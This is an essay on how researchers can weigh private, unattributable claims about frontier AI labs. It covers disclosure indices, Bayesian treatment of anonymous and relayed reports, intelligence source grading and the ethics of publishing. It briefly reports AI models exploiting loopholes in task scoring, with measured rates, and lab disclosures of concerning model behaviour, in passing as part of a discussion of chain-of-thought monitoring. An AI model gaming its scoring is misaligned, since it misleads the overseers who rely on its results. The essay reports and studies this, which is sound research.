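# Research that relies on private, unattributable claims about frontier AI labs

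## What outsiders can and cannot learn about frontier labs

Frontier labs are the few companies that train the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These labs publish part of their work, and outside researchers who want to study the rest often depend on what lab employees tell them in private.

In a typical case, a university researcher has dinner with a friend who trains models at a frontier lab. The friend mentions that when the lab rewards its model for solving problems, it bases the reward only on the final answer, never on the reasoning the model writes first. The researcher thinks this could be the basis for a paper. If the reasoning has never been rewarded for looking good, it is more likely to show how the model actually reached its answer, and people watching for misbehaviour could rely on it more. But the friend does not want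 to be named, the lab has published nothing on the point, and the researcher can think of no experiment from outside the lab that would settle it.

### How a lab makes a model

The first stage is pretraining. The lab feeds a neural network an enormous amount of text, and the network predicts each next word, or piece of a word, from the ones before it. After every prediction, an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, so that the right word becomes slightly more probable. The resulting network can continue almost any text plausibly, but it makes a poor assistant because it may respond to a question with a list of further questions.

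The lab then fine-tunes the model by continuing its training on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour it wants, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people look at pairs of answers and pick the better one. The lab uses their choices to train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer, then adjusts the main model until the second model scores its answers highly.

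For tasks that have a right answer, the lab doesn't need human judges. It gives the model a maths or programming problem, runs many attempts, and has a grader score each one. The grader may be a program that runs the code against tests, or another model with a marking scheme. Training makes whatever led to high scores more likely. Models trained this way usually write out a chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. That text changes during training because some ways of reasoning lead to right answers more often than others.

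The friend's remark at dinner was about this last stage. If the grader reads the chain of thought, the model may learn to write reasoning that scores well, whether or not that reasoning produces the answer. A grader that reads only answers removes most of that pressure, but perhaps not all. The same weights produce both the answer and the reasoning, so habits the model learns for its answers can carry over into its reasoning.

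### What labs publish

The most systematic measure of disclosure is a yearly index. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how many of 100 specific facts they had made public. The average was 40.69. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and xAI 14. This edition came out in December 2025 and rates models that the labs have since replaced, but there seems to be no newer one. The Brazilian magazine Exame still reported it as the current edition in October 2026, in *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026).

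The average score had been 58 a year earlier. Part of the drop comes from harder questions, since 55 of the 100 indicators are new and only nine stayed the same, but part of it looks like a real decline in transparency. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, its flagship at the time. Google released its Gemini 2.5 documents late enough to draw the attention of British lawmakers. The companies also cooperated less. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of those contacted agreed to submit a report on themselves, down from 74% the year before.

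Companies are most secretive about pretraining. The average company earned 15% of the points for disclosing the size and make-up of its training data, and 26% for disclosing computing power. OpenAI, Google, Amazon and xAI scored zero for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. Test results are easier to find. Twelve of the 13 companies publish evaluations of what their models can do, but only IBM and AI21 Labs release the code and prompts an outsider would need to repeat the tests. No company adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with the test questions.

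About half of the companies disclose their training stages and the objective of each, but a company can earn both points with a fairly general description. None of the 100 indicators covers what the grader gets to read, so even a perfect score would not confirm what the researcher's friend said at dinner.

Competition is a major reason labs disclose so little. A lab that has spent heavily on computing has little reason to help its rivals catch up. Copyright holders are suing several developers, and anything a company publishes about its training data may help the plaintiffs. Wan and colleagues argue that labs also have more reason to publish good capability results, which help sell the product, than risks, which invite lawsuits. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar complaint about products already in use. Only the labs hold the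 user logs, incident reports, fine-tuning data and internal evaluation metrics, and they have economic reasons not to disclose bad news. Some companies also cite security, and employment contracts usually require staff to keep information confidential.

Wan and colleagues attribute the differences between companies mostly to choice, because IBM operates under the same copyright law and published nearly everything. That seems right but incomplete, since IBM had less to lose by publishing. It puts the entire cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, and it sells to businesses that want to know where the data came from. A lab competing to have the most capable model gives up more when it publishes its methods.

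### Naming the source and checking the claim

People who argue about anonymous sources often confuse whether the researcher can name the person who made a claim with whether readers can check the claim without trusting that person.

IBM puts its name to its account of its training data, and Stanford HAI describes IBM as the only company to give outside researchers enough detail to replicate the data. IBM also gives outside parties, such as auditors, access to the data.

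Outsiders may be unable to check a claim even when they know who made it. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development, up from almost nothing in February. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* explains the term: Claude takes a task from a high-level prompt to a finished result, and a human mainly reviews and approves. Anyone can cite the figure and hold Anthropic to it later, but nobody outside the company can examine the tasks and recount them. Anthropic says it plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk teams, which might eventually change this.

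Outsiders can test some claims even when the source is anonymous. Suppose an unnamed employee says that her company's newest model often exploits loopholes in how tasks are scored instead of doing the work. Because the model is on sale, a researcher can measure how often this happens and no longer has to rely on the employee's word. Outsiders already take such measurements. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reported in December 2026 that tests by Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, found this behaviour in 0.8% of cases for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

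Some claims about frontier labs have no named source, and outsiders cannot test them. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026), Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research discusses OpenAI's early secrecy about combining reinforcement learning with chain of thought. He adds in passing that, from what he hears, OpenAI wrongly assumed the other companies already knew about the technique. He gives no source, and the claim is about what people at one company believed some years ago, so readers can only decide whether to trust him.

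The same is true of the remark at dinner, because the friend wants to stay anonymous and the grader is inside the lab. If she let the researcher print her name, readers would know whom they were trusting but still couldn't check what she said. From here on, a *private claim* means a statement about a lab's practice, heard from someone with inside access, where the researcher cannot name the source, readers cannot check the content, or both.

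### What inside access is worth

In May 2026, Shlegeris estimated, in months, how much outsiders miss. He compared seeing what staff see, as an employee of a frontier company, with learning now everything he would know as an outsider *n* months later. He then asked how large *n* would have to be for him to value the two equally, counting only information that helps to make AI go well. His median guess was 2.5 months.

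He calls it a guess and writes that he is "not very sure" about his conclusion. The lab employees he asked gave similar answers, but he would like someone to run a proper survey.

The 2.5-month figure also depends on how much private information the outsider already has. Shlegeris often talks to lab researchers, although those he knows through safety work mostly tell him only what their employers would approve of. He also hears industry rumours, and the imaginary crystal ball in his estimate would show him future rumours too. He is therefore 2.5 months behind despite hearing many private claims, and a researcher who reads only published papers must be further behind. Insiders also have to wait for news of competitors, and companies keep some projects secret from their own staff. Even so, Shlegeris estimates that being a technical employee closes more than half of the gap in knowledge between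 someone like him and the chief executive.

He thinks insiders gain most in safety work, because they know which problems turn up when a lab trains a model to behave well and how the lab deals with them. His main example is character training, which shapes a model's personality and values. He says the public knows very little about how frontier companies do it. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post disagreed, pointing out that OpenAI writes about its model spec, a document on how its models should behave, and that Anthropic has written about personas and worked on an open implementation. They can both be right, since a lab can describe the character it wants without revealing how it trains that character or how that training interacts with the rest. It is less clear how much the hidden part matters. Some employees told Shlegeris that inside information had moderately changed their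 views on the risk of misaligned AI, and others said it had not changed them much.

Labs have sometimes had new capabilities for months before the public saw them. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. Its first reasoning model, o1, existed in some form under the name Q* by November 2023, ten months before its public release. Shlegeris doubts that such long leads are still common, because competition pushes companies to release models soon after testing them. Anthropic decided against releasing a model called Mythos, but still published evaluation results a month after it began using the model internally. Insiders can also misjudge what they have, and the response to ChatGPT seems to have surprised the people who built it.

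He ranks **algorithms and architecture** last, with a few exceptions. One is the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how best to divide computing power between a larger model and more training data. People at Anthropic and OpenAI knew these laws before DeepMind published them, and knowing them early would have helped outsiders forecast progress. The other exceptions are the method behind o1 and the finding that simply scaling up reinforcement learning on long, many-step tasks would not bring massive gains. He thinks OpenAI's staff knew this finding well before anyone else. In general, though, he thinks the labs have few important algorithmic secrets, because models with freely downloadable weights are not far behind the closed ones. But he notes in a footnote that the makers of open models probably trained them largely on the outputs of other models, so their algorithms may lag further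 behind than their performance suggests.

A measure in months works best for secrets that eventually come out, as Chinchilla and o1 did, and less well for the researcher's problem. Shlegeris says he too would like to know more about how labs train reasoning models, particularly how much pressure on the answer spills over to the chain of thought, which is almost exactly what the friend was talking about. The lab might publish this next month or never, and an average of 2.5 months across all kinds of information doesn't help the researcher guess which.

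Shlegeris expects the gap to shrink for a while as competition speeds up releases, and then perhaps to grow a great deal. It would start growing if one company pulled clearly ahead, for instance because its own AI systems were speeding up its research. That company could keep its best models for internal use without fear of losing customers. Labs are also moving from plain models to finished products, which show less of how the underlying model works. Gossip might also stop reaching outsiders. Each month of delay would leave outsiders further behind, because more would happen in that month.

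Anthropic's 26% figure suggests that AI systems have begun to take over some of that research, but it does not show that any lab has the solid lead his scenario needs. Labs also face pressure to be more open. Shlegeris mentions SB-53, a California law under which companies report to a state office every three months on the risks of models they use internally. Scripps News reported that, in the same week as Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI disclosed six incidents from the previous six months in which its models behaved in unexpected or concerning ways. OpenAI called that reporting voluntary, as no industry-wide standard for it exists.

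## How much weight a private claim deserves

The researcher cannot check what the friend said at dinner, but he still has to decide how far to believe it. Suppose that before the conversation he thought there was a 30% chance that the lab's grader reads only final answers. The remark ought to raise that figure, and by how much depends on two other probabilities:

- *h* is the chance of hearing the report if the claim is true.
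- *f* is the chance of hearing the report if the claim is false.

Dividing *h* by *f* gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the report favours the claim. If a friend at a lab would say the same thing however the lab trained its models, the ratio is 1, and her report tells the researcher nothing about whether the claim is true, even if she runs the training team.

### One report

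If the friend describes her lab's training correctly 80% of the time, then *h* is 0.8, *f* is 0.2 and the ratio is 4. Suppose there are 100 labs with one such friend at each, and 30 of the labs grade only the answers. At those 30 labs, 24 friends make the remark. At the other 70, 14 friends make it even though it is false. So 24 of the 38 friends who make the remark are right, and the researcher's belief should rise from 30% to 63%.

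The general rule is Bayes' theorem. It is simplest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

*odds after the report = odds before the report × h/f*

The researcher starts at 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Multiplying by 4 gives 1.71, and converting back, 1.71/2.71 is 63%.

The result depends heavily on the starting figure. A colleague who thought the claim 10% likely would go to 31% after the same dinner, and one who thought it 60% likely would go to 86%. They could agree completely on how reliable the friend is and still disagree about what is happening at the lab. So the researcher helps a colleague more by reporting what he heard, and from what sort of person, than by saying he is 63% sure. If she treats the 63% as new evidence, she counts his prior opinion as though it were information from the lab.

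For a single report, only the ratio of *h* to *f* matters, not their absolute sizes. Lab employees mostly keep quiet about training, so the actual chance of hearing such a remark might be 8% if the claim is true and 2% if it is false, which still gives a ratio of 4.

Nobody can measure *h* and *f* for a dinner companion. If the researcher thinks their ratio could be anywhere from 2 to 8, his belief afterwards could be anywhere from 46% to 77%, and quoting 63% would be too precise. The arithmetic is more useful for comparisons, such as whether a second source would help more than a better-placed one.

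### A second source may be the first one again

A week later, another employee of the same lab tells the researcher the same thing. If she reached her view separately and is as reliable as the friend, he can multiply his odds by 4 again. The joint ratio is then 16, and his belief rises to 87%.

But the colleague may only be repeating what the friend told her. Suppose there is a 75% chance of this and a 25% chance that she is speaking from her own knowledge. If the claim is true, the friend makes the remark with probability 0.8, and the colleague then makes it too with probability 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8, or 0.95. The chance of hearing it from both is 0.8 × 0.95, or 0.76. If the claim is false, that chance is 0.2 × (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.2), or 0.16. Dividing 0.76 by 0.16 gives a joint ratio of 4.75, so the researcher should be 67% sure, four percentage points more than after the first conversation.

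| Chance that the second person is repeating the first | Joint likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16 | 87% |
| 25% | 8.5 | 78% |
| 50% | 6 | 72% |
| 75% | 4.75 | 67% |
| 100% | 4 | 63% |

Even a one-in-four chance of copying nearly halves the joint ratio. Twenty employees who all heard the claim from the friend provide no more evidence than one.

The absolute sizes of *h* and *f* cancelled out for one report, but they matter for two. For the tight-lipped staff, with *h* at 8%, *f* at 2% and the same 75% chance of repetition, the joint ratio is only about 4.1 and belief is only 64%. When people rarely volunteer such claims on their own, a second person who makes one is very probably repeating what they heard.

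Two people may also not be independent sources even if they have never spoken to each other. They may have read the same outdated internal memo, or heard the same talk by someone who was guessing. Sources at different companies may not be independent either. Buck Shlegeris, whose 2.5-month estimate appeared above, says some AI companies track rumours about their competitors well, and that he often gets great gossip about one company from friends at another. If he hears the same thing about OpenAI from someone at OpenAI and someone at Anthropic, he may have two independent sources, or the person at Anthropic may be repeating a rumour that came from OpenAI.

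The researcher can sometimes find out whether two people's claims have separate origins by asking both how they know. If one describes a meeting she attended and the other a piece of code he reviewed, the origins are probably separate. If they use the same unusual phrase, the researcher should suspect a shared origin.

### What a chain of people does to a claim

Often the researcher hears the employee's remark only through a go-between. Suppose the go-between passes it on accurately with probability 0.8, and otherwise is equally likely to report "the grader reads only answers" or "the grader reads the reasoning too".

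If the claim is true, the chance that the researcher hears it is now 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.74. If it is false, the chance is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.26. The ratio drops from 4 to 2.8, and his belief rises to only 55% instead of 63%. With another go-between of the same kind, the probabilities become 0.69 and 0.31, the ratio is 2.2 and his belief is 49%. Each go-between removes a fifth of the remaining gap between the two probabilities. After ten of them, his belief would be 33%, barely above where it started.

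Treating a garbled retelling as a coin toss is fairly optimistic, because a go-between who has half forgotten a story may tend to fill it in with the more interesting version. If every garbled retelling comes out as "the grader reads only answers", then after one relay *h* is 0.84 and *f* is 0.36, so the ratio is 2.3 and belief is 50%. The researcher hears the claim more often than before, but hearing it is weaker evidence that it is true.

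Retelling also tends to strip out qualifications. The friend may have said that she thinks her team doesn't grade reasoning on maths problems. By the second telling, that could become a claim that the lab never grades reasoning. The researcher retells the claim himself when he passes it to his co-author, and it may have passed between several people inside the lab before anyone outside heard it.

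### Where the numbers come from

The most useful question to ask the friend is whether she saw the thing or heard about it, since the two remarks can sound the same at a dinner party. If she wrote the grader, she knows what it takes as input, but if a colleague told her about it, the claim has already been relayed once and her ratio may be nearer 2.8 than 4.

Her job also matters, because companies keep some projects secret even from their own staff. Someone who trains the model on programming problems may know her own grader well and assume that the conversation team's grader works the same way. She would then say that the lab never grades reasoning whether or not that was true of the other team, which raises *f* for the broad claim but not for the narrower claim about her own team. The researcher should use the version that the insider could have seen for herself. Knowing the date of the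 claim helps too, because labs change their methods between models, and even a sincere insider can be mistaken about current practice.

A speaker's motives affect the ratio by changing the same two numbers. An employee who owns shares in the company, or who wants her friend to think well of her work, has some reason to say that the training is careful even when it is not, which raises *f*. Someone who left on bad terms has a reason to say the opposite, so her complaints should be discounted too. A remark that could harm the speaker's own interests usually deserves more weight, since she would be less likely to make it if it were false. For example, an employee gains little by falsely saying that her own project trained a model badly.

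Staff also choose what to pass on. Shlegeris's contacts in AI safety mostly tell him only what their employers would approve of, but other researchers occasionally volunteer what look like leaks of important proprietary information. He also talks a lot to employees who want him to be well informed but don't want to betray their employer's trust. They tell him a fair amount that isn't widely known but isn't a major commercial secret.

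This kind of selection doesn't necessarily make any single report less believable. Suppose the friend never lies but changes the subject whenever the truth would embarrass her lab. She says that the grader reads only answers if that is true, but talks about something else if it also reads the reasoning, so silence can itself be evidence. She would almost never make the remark if it were false (her *f* is close to zero), so when she does make it, the researcher has very good reason to believe it.

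Adding up a source's claims can mislead a researcher even when every claim is true. For example, a lab might have ten reassuring practices and ten worrying ones, and over a year of dinners a source there might mention eight of the first kind and one of the second. A researcher who simply counted would conclude that almost nine-tenths of the lab's practices are sound, when the right figure is half. The researcher can partly correct for this by choosing the questions instead of collecting whatever the source volunteers.

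The researcher also has to watch the wording. A lab might let its employees say "we don't grade the reasoning" if that is true of training on maths and code, even though another stage of training rewards the model for reasoning politely. A friend who works there can then repeat the sentence in good faith. If the researcher's paper needs the claim to hold for all of training, he may be quite likely to hear that sentence even when the claim he needs is false.

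### Reports of what an institution thinks

Some private claims are about what the people in an institution believe. Someone who works on AI policy may say that a lab's leaders privately favour regulation, or that a government department takes catastrophic risk more seriously than its speeches suggest. *Skepticism towards claims about the views of powerful institutions* (tlevin, 2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that listeners should discount such reports, particularly when the institution supposedly agrees with the speaker.

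In the post, a character called Alice says that a powerful institution is closer to her position on some controversial subject than people realize. Alice may well have inside contacts. But she may have met them by living in the same place or working in the same field, or she may have persuaded them herself, so they probably agree with her more than their colleagues do. They also benefit from seeming to agree, because Alice is more likely to help than obstruct people she thinks are on her side. If they say they have passed on her idea and it was well received, she may feel she owes them a favour.

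Alice has her own incentives too. The institution may listen to her more if she speaks well of it, and saying that it holds a view may encourage it to adopt that view. If she raises money or hires people to influence the institution, she needs donors and recruits to believe that it can be influenced. She may have publicly predicted that it would adopt the view. Even if she has no strategic motive, confirmation bias could lead her to mistake a polite answer for agreement.

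Bob shares Alice's position but reports that the institution is against them. tlevin thinks Bob also deserves some suspicion, though less than Alice. Bob might have predicted the disagreement, or he might be courting a rival institution and want to show which side he is on. If his job is to influence the rival, he also benefits with funders when the first institution seems impossible to persuade. Overall, tlevin still expects the pressure to claim agreement to be stronger, roughly in proportion to the institution's power.

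For these reasons, *f* might be large for Alice. Suppose she would report agreement 90% of the time if the institution agreed with her, and 60% of the time if it didn't, because her contacts would sound sympathetic either way. Her ratio is 1.5. A listener who started at 30% should move only to 39%, even if Alice is honest and has excellent access. If Bob's biases are weaker, his report moves the listener further in the other direction. The figures are invented, but they show why it matters more who Alice's contacts are than how many she has. Five sympathetic people in one office are likely to be sympathetic for the same reason.

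The post calls claims like Alice's valuable evidence. It advises readers to give somewhat more weight to their own reading of the institution, but only to the extent that they are less biased than she is. A reader who hopes Alice is wrong is biased too. A commenter added that such claims can be a way of arguing for Alice's own opinion, which looks better if a respected institution shares it or a hated one opposes it.

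It is also unclear what would make Alice's report true. A claim that a grader receives the chain of thought is either true or false, but a company with thousands of employees may have no single opinion on regulation. A reader commented under the post that the average view inside the company may also matter much less than the view of the people who make the decisions. A report that a named committee voted for a policy would therefore deserve far more weight than a report that "people at the lab" are worried, even if both came from the same friend.

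### Whether lab staff are good judges of their own models

Employees also pass on judgements about their models. The friend might say that her lab's newest model is well aligned, meaning that it reliably does what its developers intend. She has used it for months and the researcher has not, but safety researchers disagree about whether he should therefore defer to her.

Some of the people who say that labs distort their own safety staff's judgement have experience inside labs. They say staff have an incentive to do work that ships in the product or makes models more capable, and to avoid thinking too hard about how a method that works today might eventually fail. They also say staff come to believe that their company winning is good for the world, trust what they can see in current models over abstract arguments about future ones, and overrate inside knowledge while underrating work done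 elsewhere. As evidence, these critics say that typical lab employees have underpredicted both capabilities progress and the appearance of frightening alignment failures.

One suggested mechanism is that insiders compare a model with its earlier versions. If those versions behaved much worse than the released one, the people who worked on them may sincerely call the released model very aligned, while an outsider who hasn't seen the earlier versions finds that it regularly misbehaves in small ways.

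Daniel Ellsberg, the American military analyst who leaked the Pentagon Papers, warned Henry Kissinger about a similar problem in government. He said that people who gain access to secret information soon begin to regard everyone without it as a fool and stop learning from them. By his estimate, it takes them two or three years to discover how often the secret information is wrong, and most lab employees have not been at their labs that long.

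But many outsiders also failed to predict the same progress, so that failure is weak evidence against lab staff in particular. Shlegeris recalls that DeepSeek's V3 model was much better than most people expected, including employees of American AI companies. Lab staff can also reply that the outside safety community is biased in the opposite direction. People who joined it because they feared AI, and whose friends fear it too, may be slow to notice good news. Someone who accepts both points might spend time with both groups and try to correct for each one's bias.

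That advice is sensible, but it doesn't mean the truth lies halfway between the two groups' views. Both groups could be biased, one much more than the other. Almost anyone can also feel like a moderate by choosing which extremes to compare themselves with. The critics' case rests largely on personal impressions, and the two groups have no agreed test that would settle the matter. Comparing the accuracy of past forecasts by lab staff and comparable outsiders would at least be a start.

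The dispute matters much more for some remarks than for others. None of the alleged distortions would make the friend misremember what her grader takes as input, but they could easily make her say "the model is well aligned" about a model that is not, which raises *f* and brings the ratio down towards 1. The researcher can do better by asking what she observed, such as how often the model cheated in last month's tests, and drawing his own conclusion.

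### How intelligence services grade their sources

Intelligence officers have long had to weigh reports they could not confirm, and many use a standard scale called the Admiralty code. British naval intelligence developed it in the 1940s, and NATO later adopted it. The officer gives each report a letter for the reliability of the source and a number for the credibility of the content.

| Source | | Content | |
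|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

The letter depends mainly on the source's record. In NATO's 2003 standard, which Dragos transcribes, an A source is "tried and trusted", while a B source has been successful in the past but still leaves some doubt. The officer should choose the number separately, based on how well the content fits everything else known about the subject. A surprising report from an excellent source could be rated A5, and a well-confirmed report from a known liar could be rated E1.

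In practice, officers rarely judge a source's reliability separately from the accuracy of its information. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, describes a US Army field exercise from the 1960s in which 87% of the ratings paired a letter with the matching number, as in A1 or C3. B2 alone made up 74%. One explanation is that B2 is the safest grade to give, because the report sounds useful and the officer doesn't sound gullible.

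Samet tested 37 army captains who were finishing an intelligence course. He asked them how probable each number, which rated a report's credibility, was given a particular letter, which rated its source's reliability, and the reverse. Only ten treated the two scales as independent, as the field manual required. The other 27 expected reliable sources to go with credible content. That was reasonable, because when a report has nothing else to support it, the reliability of its source is the best available guide to whether it is true.

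The captains gave the number, which grades the content, far more weight than the letter, which grades the source. On average, they put the chance that a report was true at 75% for an E1 report and 38% for an A5 report. Lowering the source by two grades had about as much effect as lowering the content by one. The captains ranked the combinations in much the same order and were fairly consistent when they repeated the tasks two weeks later, but they disagreed about what the words meant. Some took "fairly reliable" to mean a 40% chance that the report was true, and others 80%.

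The captains' disagreement about what "fairly reliable" means is large enough to lead to a bad decision. If they were starting from even odds, 40% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 0.67 and 80% to 4. A reader who began at 30% and learned that a claim came from a "fairly reliable" source could end up at 22% or 63%, depending on which captain's meaning they adopted. Readers of an academic paper that cites "a well-placed source" have the same problem.

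In a more recent study, Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) found that the source counted for more. They showed combinations of the grades to 74 intelligence analysts and 175 people without that background. Better letters and better numbers both raised the ratings, and when the two conflicted, neither consistently had more influence on judgements of accuracy. The analysts rated E1 as somewhat more accurate than A5, but showed no such difference when the conflict was milder. When asked how trustworthy the information was, however, they favoured the report with the better source in all three comparisons. Samet's captains may have paid more attention to the content because he gave them a concrete situation, a camp that might come under attack.

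The wording of the question therefore seems to matter. A researcher who asks whether he trusts what a friend told him at dinner may end up thinking mostly about the friend, and he would do better to ask how likely the claim is to be accurate. Professional experience seemed to make little difference, since the two groups in the study by Kelly and colleagues responded in broadly similar ways.

The top grade for content, a 1, means "confirmed by other sources", but the scale has no separate place to record whether those sources got the claim from one another. This matters a great deal for rumours about labs. Samet asks what confirmation should mean when a few sources all report the same highly improbable thing. Officers are supposed to look for independent confirmation, but a 1 on the finished report doesn't show how hard anyone looked. With the numbers used earlier, two sources could justify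 a probability of 87% if they were independent, but only 67% if one got the claim from the other.

Under the code, the researcher's friend is an F. He has never been able to check anything she told him, so she has no track record, and more conversations would not give her one unless her lab published something he could check her claims against. He would probably be tempted to rate her a B. Rating her an F would at least remind him that his confidence comes from liking her and knowing where she works, which give him some reason to trust her but don't show that she has been right before.

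Samet proposed replacing the pair of grades with a single probability that the report is true, taking everything into account, and keeping a separate record of each source. That would remove the confusion over words, but it would also mix the officer's prior opinion with the strength of the new evidence, so a reader with a different prior could not easily separate the two. A likelihood ratio avoids this, although it is harder to explain quickly. With either method, the people who supply the numbers need to find out how often they were right. An intelligence officer usually learns whether the camp came under attack, but the researcher may wait years to learn what the grader read.

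## Whether to use what cannot be cited

After the dinner, the researcher thinks there is a 63% chance that the lab's grader reads only final answers. He wants to write about monitoring chains of thought, and the remark is his best reason to think the work would be useful. He could keep the remark out of his research, let it influence what he studies without mentioning it, or print it and say that it came from someone he cannot name.

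### Leaving it out

Under the strictest rule, a paper may rely only on what its readers can check. Wikipedia similarly bars editors from adding what they know first-hand unless a reliable publication has reported it. The Foundation Model Transparency Index also counts only what companies have made public.

The rule protects readers from an author who misheard, exaggerated or invented a conversation. It also puts researchers on a more equal footing, because a critic with no friends at any lab can examine every step of the argument. It protects the friend too, as long as the researcher doesn't repeat her remark elsewhere.

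If researchers use only what they can cite, labs control most of the evidence. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) concludes that for now AI labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Outside testing only partly changes this, because contracts can restrict the testers too. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) relays a report that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over evaluators' publications because they worried about trade secrets. Researchers who use only published material and don't correct for the labs' preference for good news will probably think better of the labs than they should.

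The rule is also hard to follow completely. The researcher can delete the remark from his draft, but it will still affect which papers he reads and which explanations he finds plausible.

### Letting it choose the question

Suppose a project on monitoring would be worth 10 points if the grader reads only answers and 2 if it doesn't, while a project on another topic would be worth 6 either way. Before the dinner, he put the chance that the grader reads only answers at 30%, so the monitoring project was worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2, or 4.4 points on average, and the other project was better. The monitoring project becomes the better choice above 50%, so at 63%, where it is worth about 7 points, he should switch.

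A private claim can be reliable enough to guide a researcher's choice of project even if it isn't reliable enough to publish. If the claim is wrong, the researcher loses some months of work, but the paper doesn't have to mislead anyone.

This approach works best when the claim suggests an experiment, because the paper can then rest on the measurement alone. A tip that a model exploits loopholes in scoring is one such claim. For the claim about the grader, the researcher can still write a conditional paper. He might train a small open model with a grader that reads only answers, see whether its reasoning stays informative, and limit his conclusion to labs that train this way. Readers could check everything except whether any lab actually uses such a grader.

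Conjecture, an AI safety company, takes a strict version of this position in its published internal rules. Its staff may work with information marked "private" and share it with agreed groups, which can include other safety organisations, but they may not put it in a paper or a forum post. The rules are meant to stop the spread of ideas that would speed up AI development, so they apply even when no source needs protection. Conjecture even wants to hide its interest in some published techniques, because that interest could draw attention to them.

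Outsiders can't criticise a reason they never see. Suppose the friend is wrong about the grader. If the researcher had printed her remark, a colleague of hers who read the paper might have written to correct him. Because he left it out, the colleague sees an ordinary paper on monitoring and finds nothing to correct. Students and funders who follow him into the topic may assume he had public reasons for choosing it. If several groups chose it after talking to the same person, their papers will look like independent judgements that the topic matters.

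Hidden confidence can also affect the results. A researcher who is privately sure that an effect exists may keep adjusting his experiment until it appears. If he tries five independent versions, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 23%. Readers who don't know about the tip have less reason to ask how many versions he tried. Publishing the test plan in advance would help, but it wouldn't reveal why he picked the topic.

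Conjecture's partial answer is "meta-honesty". Its staff should not volunteer that they are keeping a secret, but if asked directly, they should admit that they follow a policy of hiding some things and explain why. That is better than a denial, but readers rarely get to question an author, and they wouldn't know there was anything to ask. The researcher could instead say in the paper that private conversations influenced his choice of topic. Readers still couldn't assess the remark, but they would know that his published reasons were incomplete.

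### Printing it with a label

Shlegeris took this approach with his unsourced remark about what OpenAI thought its competitors knew. Journalists do the same under more formal rules. NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* relays a Washington Post report on Google DeepMind contracts in London that ban staff from ever criticising the company. Two current employees spoke to the Post anonymously because they feared action from the company, and the newspaper reviewed a contract. Readers could see why the sources were unnamed and what else supported the claim.

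Google responded that, for new hires only, it had dropped the part of the clause that applies after employment ends. This more or less confirmed that the clause existed. Two former colleagues had already criticised the clause under their own names, so the anonymous employees don't deserve all the credit for this.

When researchers state the private claims they rely on, people who know better can reply, and readers who distrust the source can see which conclusions depend on it. Readers also can't follow tlevin's advice to discount claims about powerful institutions if those claims influenced the work without being mentioned.

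But a label does little to help readers decide how far to believe the claim. The army captains described above disagreed widely about what "fairly reliable" meant, and "a person familiar with the lab's training" is vaguer still. A dishonest author can also write the same sentence as an honest one. Printing the claim also shows it to the people most able to work out who made it.

The choice should depend on how the paper uses the claim. If the claim only helped the researcher pick a topic, a sentence disclosing that is enough. If the conclusion doesn't follow without the claim, it is an *essential premise*, and he has to print it or weaken the conclusion. He can't write that people can trust this particular lab's monitoring while leaving out the only evidence about how the lab trains its model. For the dinner remark, the conditional paper seems best, because it loses fairly little and the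 friend takes almost no risk.

### What the friend has agreed to

A friend who tells a researcher something over dinner has not given him permission to publish it. She may be happy for him to think about her remark but not to tell his co-author, or she may accept an anonymous sentence as long as it doesn't mention her team. He should ask about each use separately and show her the exact wording before he submits the paper. Conjecture warns its staff to assume that information will stay public once it is public.

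The friend can accept a risk to herself, but the information may not be hers to release. Under Conjecture's rules, a private project can become public only if every member agrees and a strong majority of trusted outsiders approves. Most dinner remarks would fail that test, but it would be a bad test for evidence of wrongdoing, since the people responsible could veto publication. A researcher has good reason to publish without a lab's consent if he learns that it is concealing a serious danger, but much less reason if he learns an interesting detail about a grader. He may also face legal risk, because American trade secret law can apply to someone who publishes a secret knowing that his source had a duty to keep it.

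### The dispute over Epoch's former researchers

People who share information in confidence may also object to uses that reveal none of it. In 2025, three researchers left Epoch AI, an organisation that measures and forecasts AI progress, to found Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate work. Some people in the AI safety community accused them of using knowledge from a collaborative project to profit from the AI boom and speed it up.

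The critics mainly argued that people will tell forecasters and evaluators less if they fear that a listener will use the information to build something they consider dangerous. They compared these conversations to confiding in a doctor or a lawyer, and pointed out that many professions restrict how members may use what they learn at work. They thought forecasting and evaluation organisations should choose their staff more carefully, and that funders might reasonably become more reluctant to support Epoch.

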